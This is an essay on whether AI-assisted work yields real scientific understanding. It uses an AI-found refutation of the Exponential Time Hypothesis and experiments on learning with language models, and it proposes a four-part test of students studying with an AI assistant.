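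However, Lean can check only the theorem someone has written in its language, which may differ from the one they meant. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, raised this worry eight days before OpenAI's announcement. If someone defined "time" so that looking up an answer in a table of any size counted as a single step, Lean could correctly verify that 3-SAT is easy, but this would not show that real computers can solve it easily.

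A person can rule out such mistakes by reading only the theorem's statement, which is usually much shorter than the proof. Szeider did this on 27 October in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* and found that OpenAI's Lean statement correctly expresses the intended result, with a slightly weaker bound that still refutes the exponential time hypothesis.

So anyone who knew about the Lean proof and Szeider's check had excellent grounds for believing that the hypothesis is false, even if they had no idea why. Fortnow wrote on 28 October that he had not verified the proof himself but that it was safe to assume the hypothesis was "toast".

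Even checking every step of a proof may not help someone understand it much. In Computational Complexity's *Reading Messy Proofs* (2026), Fortnow recalls that in 1985 his supervisor, Michael Sipser, asked him to read a manuscript by Johan Håstad. Fortnow spent many hours on it, until he felt he had checked the whole proof. When he began to present the details, Sipser stopped him and asked for the intuition behind the proof, and Fortnow "had nothing". He only really understood the result years later, when he and Sophie Laplante wrote a different proof of it.

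Fortnow knew all the steps that mattered to whether Håstad's proof was right, so the proof was not epistemically opaque to him. His experience suggests that someone can know all those steps without understanding why the theorem holds. Conversely, an engineer can understand why a plane sways even though her simulation is opaque to her.

### How people began to understand it

OpenAI called its manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and asked outside experts to organise groups that would turn them into scientific understanding. For this result it chose Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali were quicker, and by 28 October each had posted a proof meant to be simple rather than to give the best possible bound. Writing such a proof well requires knowing which parts of the argument refute the hypothesis and which only improve the bound. That is a kind of what-if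 inference about what the proof would still establish if some part were missing.

In mathematics, what-if inferences are about what follows if we change the problem or the method, since a theorem couldn't have been false. For example, Szeider's note uses OpenAI's own choices of parameters to show that the best version of the new method tries every possibility unless the puzzle has at least 2^131,071 variables and clauses (people and conditions in the host's puzzle), a number with 39,457 digits. No computer could store such a puzzle, so the host should keep using the old method. Szeider expressly did not judge whether OpenAI's proof was correct, so a person can understand something about how a method behaves before knowing that it works.

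Fortnow's post on Computational Complexity answers another what-if question. Subset Sum is the problem of deciding whether some of the numbers in a list add up to a given total. We can translate it into 3-SAT, but the translation adds too many variables for the new method to speed it up. Suppose a list of 100 numbers becomes a puzzle with 10,000 variables. Even with a c of 0.1, solving it would take 2^1,000 steps, while the best existing method for Subset Sum takes about 2^50. Someone who knows only that the hypothesis is false might still expect a speedup.

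A month after the announcement, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass posted an 18-page proof that they describe as elementary and self-contained. Cook (2026), *An elementary refutation of ETH*, quotes them as saying that they used ChatGPT extensively to study the problem, try out constructions and turn sketches into formal proofs, but that the main ideas behind the constructions were their own. ChatGPT was at least an aid. If they worked out steps by revising text on the screen, that text may also have been part of their understanding of the proof, as Barbara's page is part of hers.

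Others could follow the argument too. By 21 November, Siggy (2026), a blogger with a PhD in physics, was outlining it for general readers in *The disproof of the Exponential Time Hypothesis*. People could learn in a minute that the hypothesis was false, but each had to do some work to understand why.

### The time between knowing and understanding

For a day or two in late October, many people knew that the hypothesis was false, but very few, if any, understood why. The accounts of understanding differ in how they describe this period.

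Kuorikoski and Ylikoski hold that scientific understanding is the community's ability to make correct what-if inferences. On 26 October, few researchers could make many such inferences about the new method, but the model that found it could perhaps have made more. If the model counts as part of the community, the community may have understood the result before any person did. Otherwise, the community began to understand it when people like Szeider, O'Donnell and Kintali started working on it. Since Kuorikoski and Ylikoski think it matters little how much of the inference happens in a brain, they have no obvious reason to exclude the model.

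Toon can say more simply that no scientist understood the result until someone connected the principles to the case. Barbara's page is part of her grasp only while she works with it. Similarly, the file containing the proof was not part of any scientist's grasp on the day Claude produced it, but it could become part of a researcher's grasp when she began to rework the proof, even though the file itself had not changed. This seems right, and it shows that we can't tell whether something is a vehicle of understanding by examining the thing alone.

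The "received view", on which understanding is knowing a correct explanation, has more difficulty with Fortnow's case, because in 1985 he knew a correct proof and could have recited its steps. Defenders could reply that some proofs don't explain, or that he knew each step without knowing the explanation the steps form together. Both replies are reasonable, but both imply that a person can have a complete and correct proof and still lack what Sipser was asking for.

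### An older argument about computer proofs

Mathematicians had a similar argument half a century ago. The four-colour theorem states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries always differ. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer. They supposed that some map needs five colours and showed that the smallest such map must contain at least one of nearly 2,000 arrangements of countries. For each arrangement, the computer then showed that a smaller map would also need five colours, so the first map could not have been the smallest. This took more than a thousand hours of computing.

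In 1979 the philosopher Thomas Tymoczko objected that nobody could survey the computer-assisted proof of the four-colour theorem, meaning read it from beginning to end and see that it works. He imagined a Martian mathematician called Simon, whose proofs are so brilliant that his colleagues eventually accept a theorem just because Simon says he has proved it. Tymoczko thought that relying on a computer was also an appeal to authority, and that accepting it changed what mathematicians mean by a proof. Paul Teller replied that whether people can survey a proof affects how they check it, not whether it is one. Teller's view has held up better. In 2005 Georges Gonthier checked the theorem with Coq, a program similar to Lean, and few people now doubt the theorem.

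Appel and Haken understood the strategy of their proof and left the computer to go through the cases. For the newer proof, Claude found the strategy, but wrote it up in a form that people could study and simplify. By Tymoczko's standard, the newer proof is better, although people contributed much less to finding it.

In his 1994 essay *On Proof and Progress in Mathematics*, the mathematician William Thurston argued that the four-colour controversy was mainly about people wanting to understand why the theorem is true as well as knowing that it is, rather than about whether the proof was correct. In his view, mathematicians succeed by helping people understand mathematics, and proving theorems is only one way to do that.

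He had learned this from experience. As a young man he proved a series of striking theorems about foliations, which are ways of dividing a space into layers. Other mathematicians then left the field, partly because they expected him to solve what remained. He came to think that he had mostly given them answers when they wanted a way of thinking about foliations. In his later work on three-dimensional spaces, he put much more effort into explaining his ideas.

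OpenAI has produced answers on a much larger scale, releasing 712 papers on 6 October 2026. Many readers complained that the papers were badly written. Fortnow replied on the blog Computational Complexity that people write unclear proofs too, and that readers can now ask an AI system to help them past a difficult step. This is a fair reply about the writing, but Thurston's colleagues left the field even though they could have asked him for help as well.

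His view leaves out some of what people want from mathematics. A researcher whose theorem assumed the Exponential Time Hypothesis needs to know that the hypothesis is false, and can act on this without understanding why. In hiring, however, some theorists now give understanding more weight. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) describes a statement by a group of theory faculty, who recommend that hiring committees consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards and test more carefully how well the candidate understands them. They suggest a "chalk talk", in which the candidate explains the work at a blackboard. Barbara would pass this test because she could write on the board, but Petra would fail it.

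### Whether the AI understands

If an AI system can make correct what-if inferences without a scientist, then by Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's definition it understands on its own, and pairing it with a scientist adds nothing. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski might welcome this result, but anyone who thinks that Petra's oracle might answer every question without understanding anything will see it as a reason to reject the definition.

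Finding one proof is good evidence of ability but doesn't show how far the ability goes. In 2024 Kristian González Barman, Henk de Regt and colleagues proposed a benchmark that would measure scientific understanding in people and machines with the same questions, about facts, explanations, and what would happen if things were different. For 3-SAT, a system might have to give the running time of the new method, explain why the computation needed for each extra variable keeps falling, and say whether the method would help with Subset Sum.

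The third kind of question is the most useful, because a system could repeat answers to the other two from its training data. It could also repeat Fortnow's answer about Subset Sum, now that he has published it, so the examiners would need to keep inventing new variations. Mathematics suits such a test because Lean can check many answers about a modified theorem. A long series of variations would also help reveal what Freeborn calls fractured understanding, in which a system succeeds on one case and fails on the next.

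Barman and colleagues take understanding to be an ability, so on their view a good enough score constitutes understanding. Chen and colleagues leave this open and recommend specifying the system, what it is supposed to understand, and whether the evidence constitutes understanding or only indicates it. The refutation could support the claim that one Claude model understands one algorithm, but not the much broader claim that language models understand complexity theory.

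They also describe two requirements that some people would add. One is that a system must have acquired its model or ability through the right causal connection to the subject, for instance through its training data. This is hard to apply to 3-SAT, because numbers and formulas don't cause anything, in people or in machines. A more suitable requirement would be that the system worked out the answer instead of copying it, and Claude could hardly have copied an answer that nobody had published.

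The other requirement is conscious experience. Chen and colleagues use the example that the sun has 1.3 million times the volume of the Earth. Many people understand this better when they see a bowling ball next to a peppercorn, and some philosophers think that a being without conscious imagination could never understand it in that way. But part of what people gain from the picture is the ability to judge roughly how many Earths would fit in a line across the sun. A machine can calculate the answer, about 109, by taking a cube root. If the machine still lacks something, it is closer to the sense of understanding, which is a poor guide to whether anyone understands.

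In *AI Scientists as Engines of Discovery*, Jimenez, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) want institutions to treat AI as an "epistemic actor" and not merely an instrument, yet they deny that language models understand concepts as humans do. They say the models encode statistical relationships, and in doing so reconstruct recognisably human concepts. Describing the models statistically doesn't show that they lack understanding, since a description of neurons firing would also leave understanding out. They also wrote in June 2026 that language models could not reliably sustain reasoning on their own. Claude has since used 14 million tokens on a single problem, which is strong evidence that this is no longer true.

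Toon's argument may also apply to those tokens, although he did not have this use in mind. A language model writes one token at a time and reads back what it has written. Claude probably could not have found the algorithm without doing this, just as Barbara can't explain Dutch roll without her notes. If Claude understands its algorithm, there is as much reason to call the text it wrote along the way a vehicle of that understanding as there is to call Barbara's notes a vehicle of hers. The idea of a vehicle would then still apply when no scientist takes part, but the understanding would be the machine's.

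Jimenez and colleagues think that people will still have to frame meaningful questions, recognise which results matter and take responsibility for where research goes. They may be right about how science should work, but a system that never chose its own problems could still understand the ones it received. When Barbara answered Tom's question about Dutch roll, she understood the answer even though the question wasn't her own.

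Giere would object that only people can have knowledge and responsibility. But being responsible for a result doesn't require understanding it, and vice versa. The head of a laboratory can be responsible for a proof that only her student understands.

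## Tests of whether people understand more with AI or only feel that they do

Barbara, Petra and Hana are imaginary, so we can stipulate what they can do. Real people have to be tested, because their sense of understanding is too unreliable for us to just ask them. Recent experiments have examined what people learn from language models and how well they judge their own performance. Many of these experiments take the AI away before the final test. This is a good way to find out whether the AI was an aid, but it can't show whether the AI was part of what people understood.

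### Mistaking access for understanding

In experiments that Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil published in 2002, people lowered their ratings of how well they understood a device once they had to explain it. Matthew Fisher, Mariel Goddu and Keil found in 2015 that searching the internet can inflate such ratings. They asked some participants to look up explanations, for instance of how a zipper works, and told others not to use the internet. Everyone then rated how well they could explain unrelated things that nobody had looked up, such as how tornadoes form. Those who had searched gave themselves higher ratings.

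Fisher, Goddu and Keil also asked participants which of several brain scans would look most like their own brain while they answered the questions. Those who had searched the internet chose scans that showed more activity, so they apparently thought the knowledge was in their heads. This was a mistake whether or not minds can extend. A defender of extended minds might still say that the searchers were right to rate their ability to explain more highly, because they could explain more with the internet than without it.

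Adhikari (2026), in *Doom Researching*, suggests that language models may strengthen this illusion, because they turn information into fluent text that resembles the user's own reasoning. In Adhikari's model, a user's perceived knowledge grows when answers are fluent, new or reassuring. Actual knowledge changes with each question according to

K′ = K + aS + bE − cO

where K and K′ are the user's actual knowledge before and after the question, S is the effort of putting the information together, E is the effort of recalling or explaining it, and O is the thinking that the user leaves to the AI. Nobody has measured the weights a, b and c. The minus sign in front of O makes sense if knowledge has to be in the head. Someone who thinks that a tool can be part of what a person knows would expect O to have a plus sign in some cases, so the model can't be used to argue against that view.

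Ylikoski suspects that scientists are as overconfident about their explanations as other people are. In *Simulation and the Sense of Understanding* (2011), Kuorikoski argued that debates about whether simulations provide understanding often confuse the feeling of understanding with understanding itself. Someone who has watched a simulated storm form many times may feel that they know why it forms, even if they couldn't say what would have prevented it.

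The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett extended this worry to AI in *Nature* in 2024. They warned that scientists may think they understand a phenomenon better than they do because an AI tool predicts it well. Scientists may also believe they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that suit AI tools, or believe that the tools have no point of view. Only the worry about prediction directly concerns what a scientist understands. Oceanographers, for example, could all understand their own results perfectly and still neglect every question that AI tools handle badly.

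Messeri and Crockett based their warning about scientists on research on other people, so it is a hypothesis. Scientists may be partly protected because they have to explain their work to referees and rivals. In Rozenblit and Keil's experiments, people lowered their ratings of their own understanding after having to explain something. This protection would be weaker if scientists let an AI system write their explanations, or if referees let one write their questions.

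### What people can do once the AI is gone

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, studied nearly a thousand high-school pupils practising mathematics. According to PsyPost, the pupils were in about fifty classes at a school in Turkey and had four 90-minute sessions in autumn 2023. One group used GPT Base, which worked like ordinary ChatGPT, and a second had no AI. A third used GPT Tutor, which had the solutions in its instructions but was supposed to guide pupils instead of giving them the answers. All the pupils then took an exam without AI.

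During practice, pupils using GPT Base got grades 48% higher than pupils without AI, and those using GPT Tutor got grades 127% higher. In the exam, pupils who had practised with GPT Base did 17% worse than those who had practised without AI, while the GPT Tutor group did about as well as the group without AI. For a pupil who would have scored 30 out of 100 both times without AI, these figures would mean 44 in practice and 25 in the exam with GPT Base, and 68 in practice and about 30 in the exam with GPT Tutor.

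GPT Base seems to have harmed learning. GPT Tutor more than doubled pupils' practice grades but made almost no difference to how well they did afterwards without it. A teacher could not have told from the practice grades alone how much the pupils had learned.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to learn Trio, a collection of ready-made code for running several tasks at once, which none of them had used before. They had up to 35 minutes to write two short programs, and half of them could use an AI assistant that would write all the code if they asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, which asked them to find faults in code, say what code does, and explain the ideas behind Trio. Some of these tasks are close to what-if inference, since finding a fault often means working out what would happen if the program ran.

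The programmers who had used AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for the others (InfoQ, 2026). (Shen and Tamkin also give the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17.) The AI group did not save a significant amount of time, although all of them finished both programs and four of the 26 programmers without AI did not. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding faults. Shen and Tamkin think the programmers without AI learned more because they ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

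People in the AI group used the assistant in different ways. Seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65% on the quiz. Four who let it write everything averaged 39%, and four who kept asking it to find or check errors averaged 24%. Two who had it write the code and then questioned it until they understood the result averaged 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose for themselves how to use the assistant. The scores may differ because better programmers are more inclined to ask good questions.

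In *Experimental Evidence of the Effects of Large Language Models Versus Web Search* (2025), Shiri Melumad and Jin Ho Yun report seven experiments with 10,462 participants in total. People learned about a topic using either a language model or web search, then wrote advice about it for a friend. Those who had used a language model wrote shorter and more generic advice. In one experiment, according to infoDOCKET (2025), 1,501 readers who did not know where the advice came from rated the language-model users' advice as less helpful and less trustworthy than advice based on web search.

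Melumad and Yun attribute this to the work each tool leaves to the user. A person who searches the web has to choose pages, read them and put the information together, while a language model provides a summary. They predicted that people using a language model would gain shallower knowledge even when both tools supplied the same core facts. Their explanation fits the idea that people come to understand something by making connections themselves. But the quality of written advice is only indirect evidence of understanding, since someone who writes brief, dull advice about growing tomatoes may still know what to do if a frost comes early.

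Other evidence is more favourable to AI. *The calculator analogy* cites four large meta-analyses from 2025, which tend to find moderate to large gains in achievement when students use language models. These results may be consistent with those of Bastani and colleagues, because an average across studies can hide the difference between a tool like GPT Base and one like GPT Tutor. It also matters whether the students still had the AI when they took the tests. Margondai and colleagues add that calculators once caused similar worries, yet meta-analyses of 79 and 54 classroom studies found that they improved students' skills. This is mildly reassuring, but students using a calculator still have to decide what to calculate, and a language model can make that decision for them.

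The most sensible conclusion is probably that people who hand a task over completely will fail to acquire the skill or will gradually lose it, but that people who stay involved can avoid much of this harm. Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) reach this conclusion in *Is AI making us stupid?*, a review of this research. They also distinguish learned skills from basic abilities such as attention and working memory. Basic abilities change little even when people train them deliberately, so handing work to AI may not change them much either.

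### Evidence about experts

None of these experiments tested working scientists on their own research. Scientists, unlike pupils, already understand much of their subject, which could make AI either safer or riskier for them. An oceanographer will notice mistakes that Joel would miss, but she may also hand over more of her work because she is confident she could do it herself.

Evidence about other experts is limited and mixed. The four chess grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's ideas did better afterwards without a computer's help. Doctors, however, may have become worse at working without AI after using it. Cash and colleagues describe a study of endoscopists, who look for growths called adenomas in the bowel. In the three months before their clinics introduced an AI detection tool, they found adenomas in 28.4% of patients. In the next three months, they found adenomas in 22.4% of the patients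 they examined without the tool.

Cash and colleagues think this may be a loss of skill. Margondai and colleagues are rightly more cautious. Only nineteen doctors took part, the patients before and after differed in ways that affect detection, and the average number of adenomas per examination did not fall significantly. Even if the doctors did get worse at spotting adenomas, they might have understood bowel cancer as well as ever, because a loss of skill shows a loss of understanding only if the understanding consists in that skill.

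### Whether AI users are fooled

People can learn less with AI and know it. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, the programmers who had used AI learned less than the others and also rated their own learning lower. People who learned from a language model in Melumad and Yun's experiments also felt that they had learned less, according to an article by Melumad.

*Performance and Metacognition Disconnect when Reasoning in Human-AI Interaction* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024) tested how accurately people judged their own performance while they still had access to AI. In the study, 246 people answered 20 logic questions from the American law-school admission test, with ChatGPT beside the questions on the screen. On average, they answered 13.0 correctly but thought they had got 16.5 right. People who reported more technical knowledge of AI judged their own scores slightly less accurately (a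 correlation of about 0.2).

This looks like an illusion that AI creates, but a second study with 452 people suggests otherwise. It included a group without AI and promised everyone extra money for an accurate guess:

| | Average guess | Average score | Overestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| With ChatGPT | 17.1 | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Without AI | 13.6 | 9.7 | 3.9 |

People who used ChatGPT and people who worked alone both overestimated their scores by nearly four questions. ChatGPT raised actual and estimated scores by about the same amount.

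In the first study, Fernandes and colleagues also asked participants how many questions they could answer without AI. The average estimate was 11.64 before they worked with ChatGPT and 11.61 afterwards. If ChatGPT had the effect that web search had in Fisher, Goddu and Keil's experiments, the second estimate should have been higher. The comparison is imperfect because logic questions have definite answers, and people are more prone to overrate their grasp of explanations. But the result is evidence against the idea that using AI automatically makes people think they have become cleverer.

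*Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) reports an experiment in which 704 people predicted their scores on a six-question final test. On average, they underestimated their scores. The average gap was 0.93 of a question for people who had worked without AI and 0.53 for people who had used ordinary AI, but the differences between the five groups were not significant.

Two other studies do point to an illusion. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the pupils who used AI in Bastani and colleagues' experiment overestimated how much they had learned. *More polished, not necessarily more learned* describes a study in which undergraduates said that ChatGPT made them more mentally engaged, but they did worse on a test than students who had used traditional methods.

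AI may sometimes give people a false sense of understanding, but the evidence that it does so more than other ways of working is mixed. Most of these researchers asked people how many answers they had got right or how much they had learned, which is not quite the same as asking how well they understand something. A more direct test would repeat Rozenblit and Keil's procedure. People could study, with or without AI, how a lock or a tide works, rate their understanding, write a full explanation by themselves, and then rate their understanding again. If AI inflates people's sense of understanding more than other ways of studying do, the AI users' ratings should fall further.

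### What taking the tool away assumes

In *The extended hollowed mind* (2025), Klein and Klein defend the usual approach to learning. They imagine a student who asks why anyone should spend years acquiring knowledge when an AI system can provide a perfect answer at once, and they reply that this "mistakes access for ability". In their view, it is often reasonable to rely on tools to look things up or carry out procedures, but people have to build in their own minds the knowledge they reason with. If they are right, a test taken without AI measures the ability that matters.

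However, the same kind of test would give the wrong result for Barbara, who can explain little about Dutch roll without paper. Even a defender of embedded cognition can count her skill in using paper as part of her understanding. Testing people without their tools therefore assumes both that understanding is inside the head and that people must be able to show it unaided.

There are still good reasons to test people without AI. Such a test shows what they have learned from the AI and can use elsewhere, which is what schools usually want to know. It also shows whether they could cope if the AI failed, or recognise an error in its work. And it prevents the AI from answering the questions for them. In an early trial of their experiment, Shen and Tamkin found that 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI had used it anyway. In another trial, about a quarter did so despite clear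 warnings. These people's quiz scores would not have shown what they had learned.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on cognitive effort and task performance*, object that testing people without the AI shows only what they have learned at one moment, not how they work with the AI. They therefore planned an experiment in which 160 students would write an essay with or without ChatGPT while instruments recorded their pupil size and the blood flow in their brains. These measurements are meant to indicate mental effort.

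Effort is a poor measure of understanding, because an expert may need far less of it than a confused student. But Chen, Wang and colleagues are right that we should look at how people work, since a final score doesn't show who connected the principles to the case. Shen and Tamkin's method seems more useful for this. They watched recordings of people's screens and noted what each person asked, what they copied and which errors they fixed themselves.

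### Testing the person and the AI together

If humans have always thought with tools, as Clark argues, it seems natural to test the person and the AI together. On Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's account, we should ask the pair new what-if questions and count the correct answers. But those answers may tell us very little about the person. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) points out that a novice with AI can produce work that looks like an expert's, because the competence is partly in the system.

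In the first study by Fernandes and colleagues, people using ChatGPT answered an average of 13.0 questions correctly, while ChatGPT alone averaged 13.65. On average, the people added nothing to the AI's score and may have lowered it slightly. About 59% of them described relying on ChatGPT heavily, typically by copying questions into it and accepting its answers. The pair's score alone would not distinguish these people from others who had worked through every question.

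A test of the pair should therefore include a comparison with the AI alone. It should also check whether users know where the pair is likely to go wrong, since a scientist who can't tell when to distrust her tool will eventually publish its mistakes. Fernandes and colleagues' results are discouraging here, since their participants thought ChatGPT alone would answer 17.7 questions correctly, about four more than it did. This may explain most of their overconfidence, because people who copy a system's answers will expect to score about as well as they think it would.

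The participants were not much better at judging single answers. They rated their confidence in each one, and if we pick a right and a wrong answer at random from the same person, that person was more confident in the right one about 62% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. People without AI in the second study did no better, at 61%. So people seem to know the limits of what they can do with ChatGPT about as badly as they know their own. That may reassure a defender of extended minds, but it should worry Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, who rely on the user to judge where a model stops applying.

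### A test with four parts

A better experiment would vary both the tool and the questions. Suppose 200 oceanography students spend a month studying tides in bays with an assistant like Hana's. Half of them, chosen at random, then lose the assistant, and all of them keep pen, paper and a calculator. Everyone answers ten familiar questions, such as what would happen if a barrage cut 10 km off a bay like the one Hana studies. They also answer ten new ones, such as what would happen if the bay were 15 m deeper. (Its natural period would fall from 13.1 hours to 12.0, closer to the 12.4 hours between high tides, so the tides would get higher.)

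The results might follow one of these patterns, with invented average scores out of ten:

| Pattern | AI, familiar | AI, new | No AI, familiar | No AI, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning | 9 | 9 | 9 | 8 |
| Dependence | 9 | 8 | 3 | 1 |
| Memorised answers | 9 | 3 | 9 | 1 |
| Misplaced trust | 9 | 3 | 9 | 8 |

If the scores showed learning, the assistant would have been an aid. Every account could then agree that the students understand bays, without needing to count the assistant as part of their understanding. If the students had only memorised answers, they would be in Joel's position, and an assistant that also failed on new questions would hardly help them.

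The accounts disagree only about the dependence pattern. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski would say the students and the assistant understand bays together. Someone who thinks people must be able to show their understanding unaided would say the students don't understand bays. Toon would need to know whether the students were making connections with the assistant's help or just passing on its answers.

We could test this by giving the same assistant to people who have never studied bays. If they also scored 9 and 8, the students would be no different from Petra with her oracle. If they scored only 2 on the new questions, the students must have brought some skill of their own. Toon and a defender of embedded cognition could both accept that result.

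Misplaced trust would be awkward for Kuorikoski and Ylikoski's account. The students would answer new questions well on their own and badly with the assistant, presumably because they believed it when it was wrong. If understanding is the ability to answer correctly, each student would understand bays better than the student and the assistant do together. Kuorikoski and Ylikoski could accept this, since a bad partner can make anyone less able. But most people would say the student still understands bays and was wrong to trust the assistant.

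Before the test, the students should also predict their scores with and without the assistant. In the dependence pattern, a student who expects 8 on the new questions with the assistant and 1 without it relies on it completely but knows it. A student who expects 8 without it has made the mistake that Fisher, Goddu and Keil found. In the misplaced-trust pattern, a student who expects 8 with the assistant is wrong about how well they will do together, but may be quite right about how well she would do alone. Fernandes and colleagues asked the people in their first study for both predictions but tested them only with ChatGPT, so nobody knows how many questions they could have answered alone, though they expected to answer 11.6.
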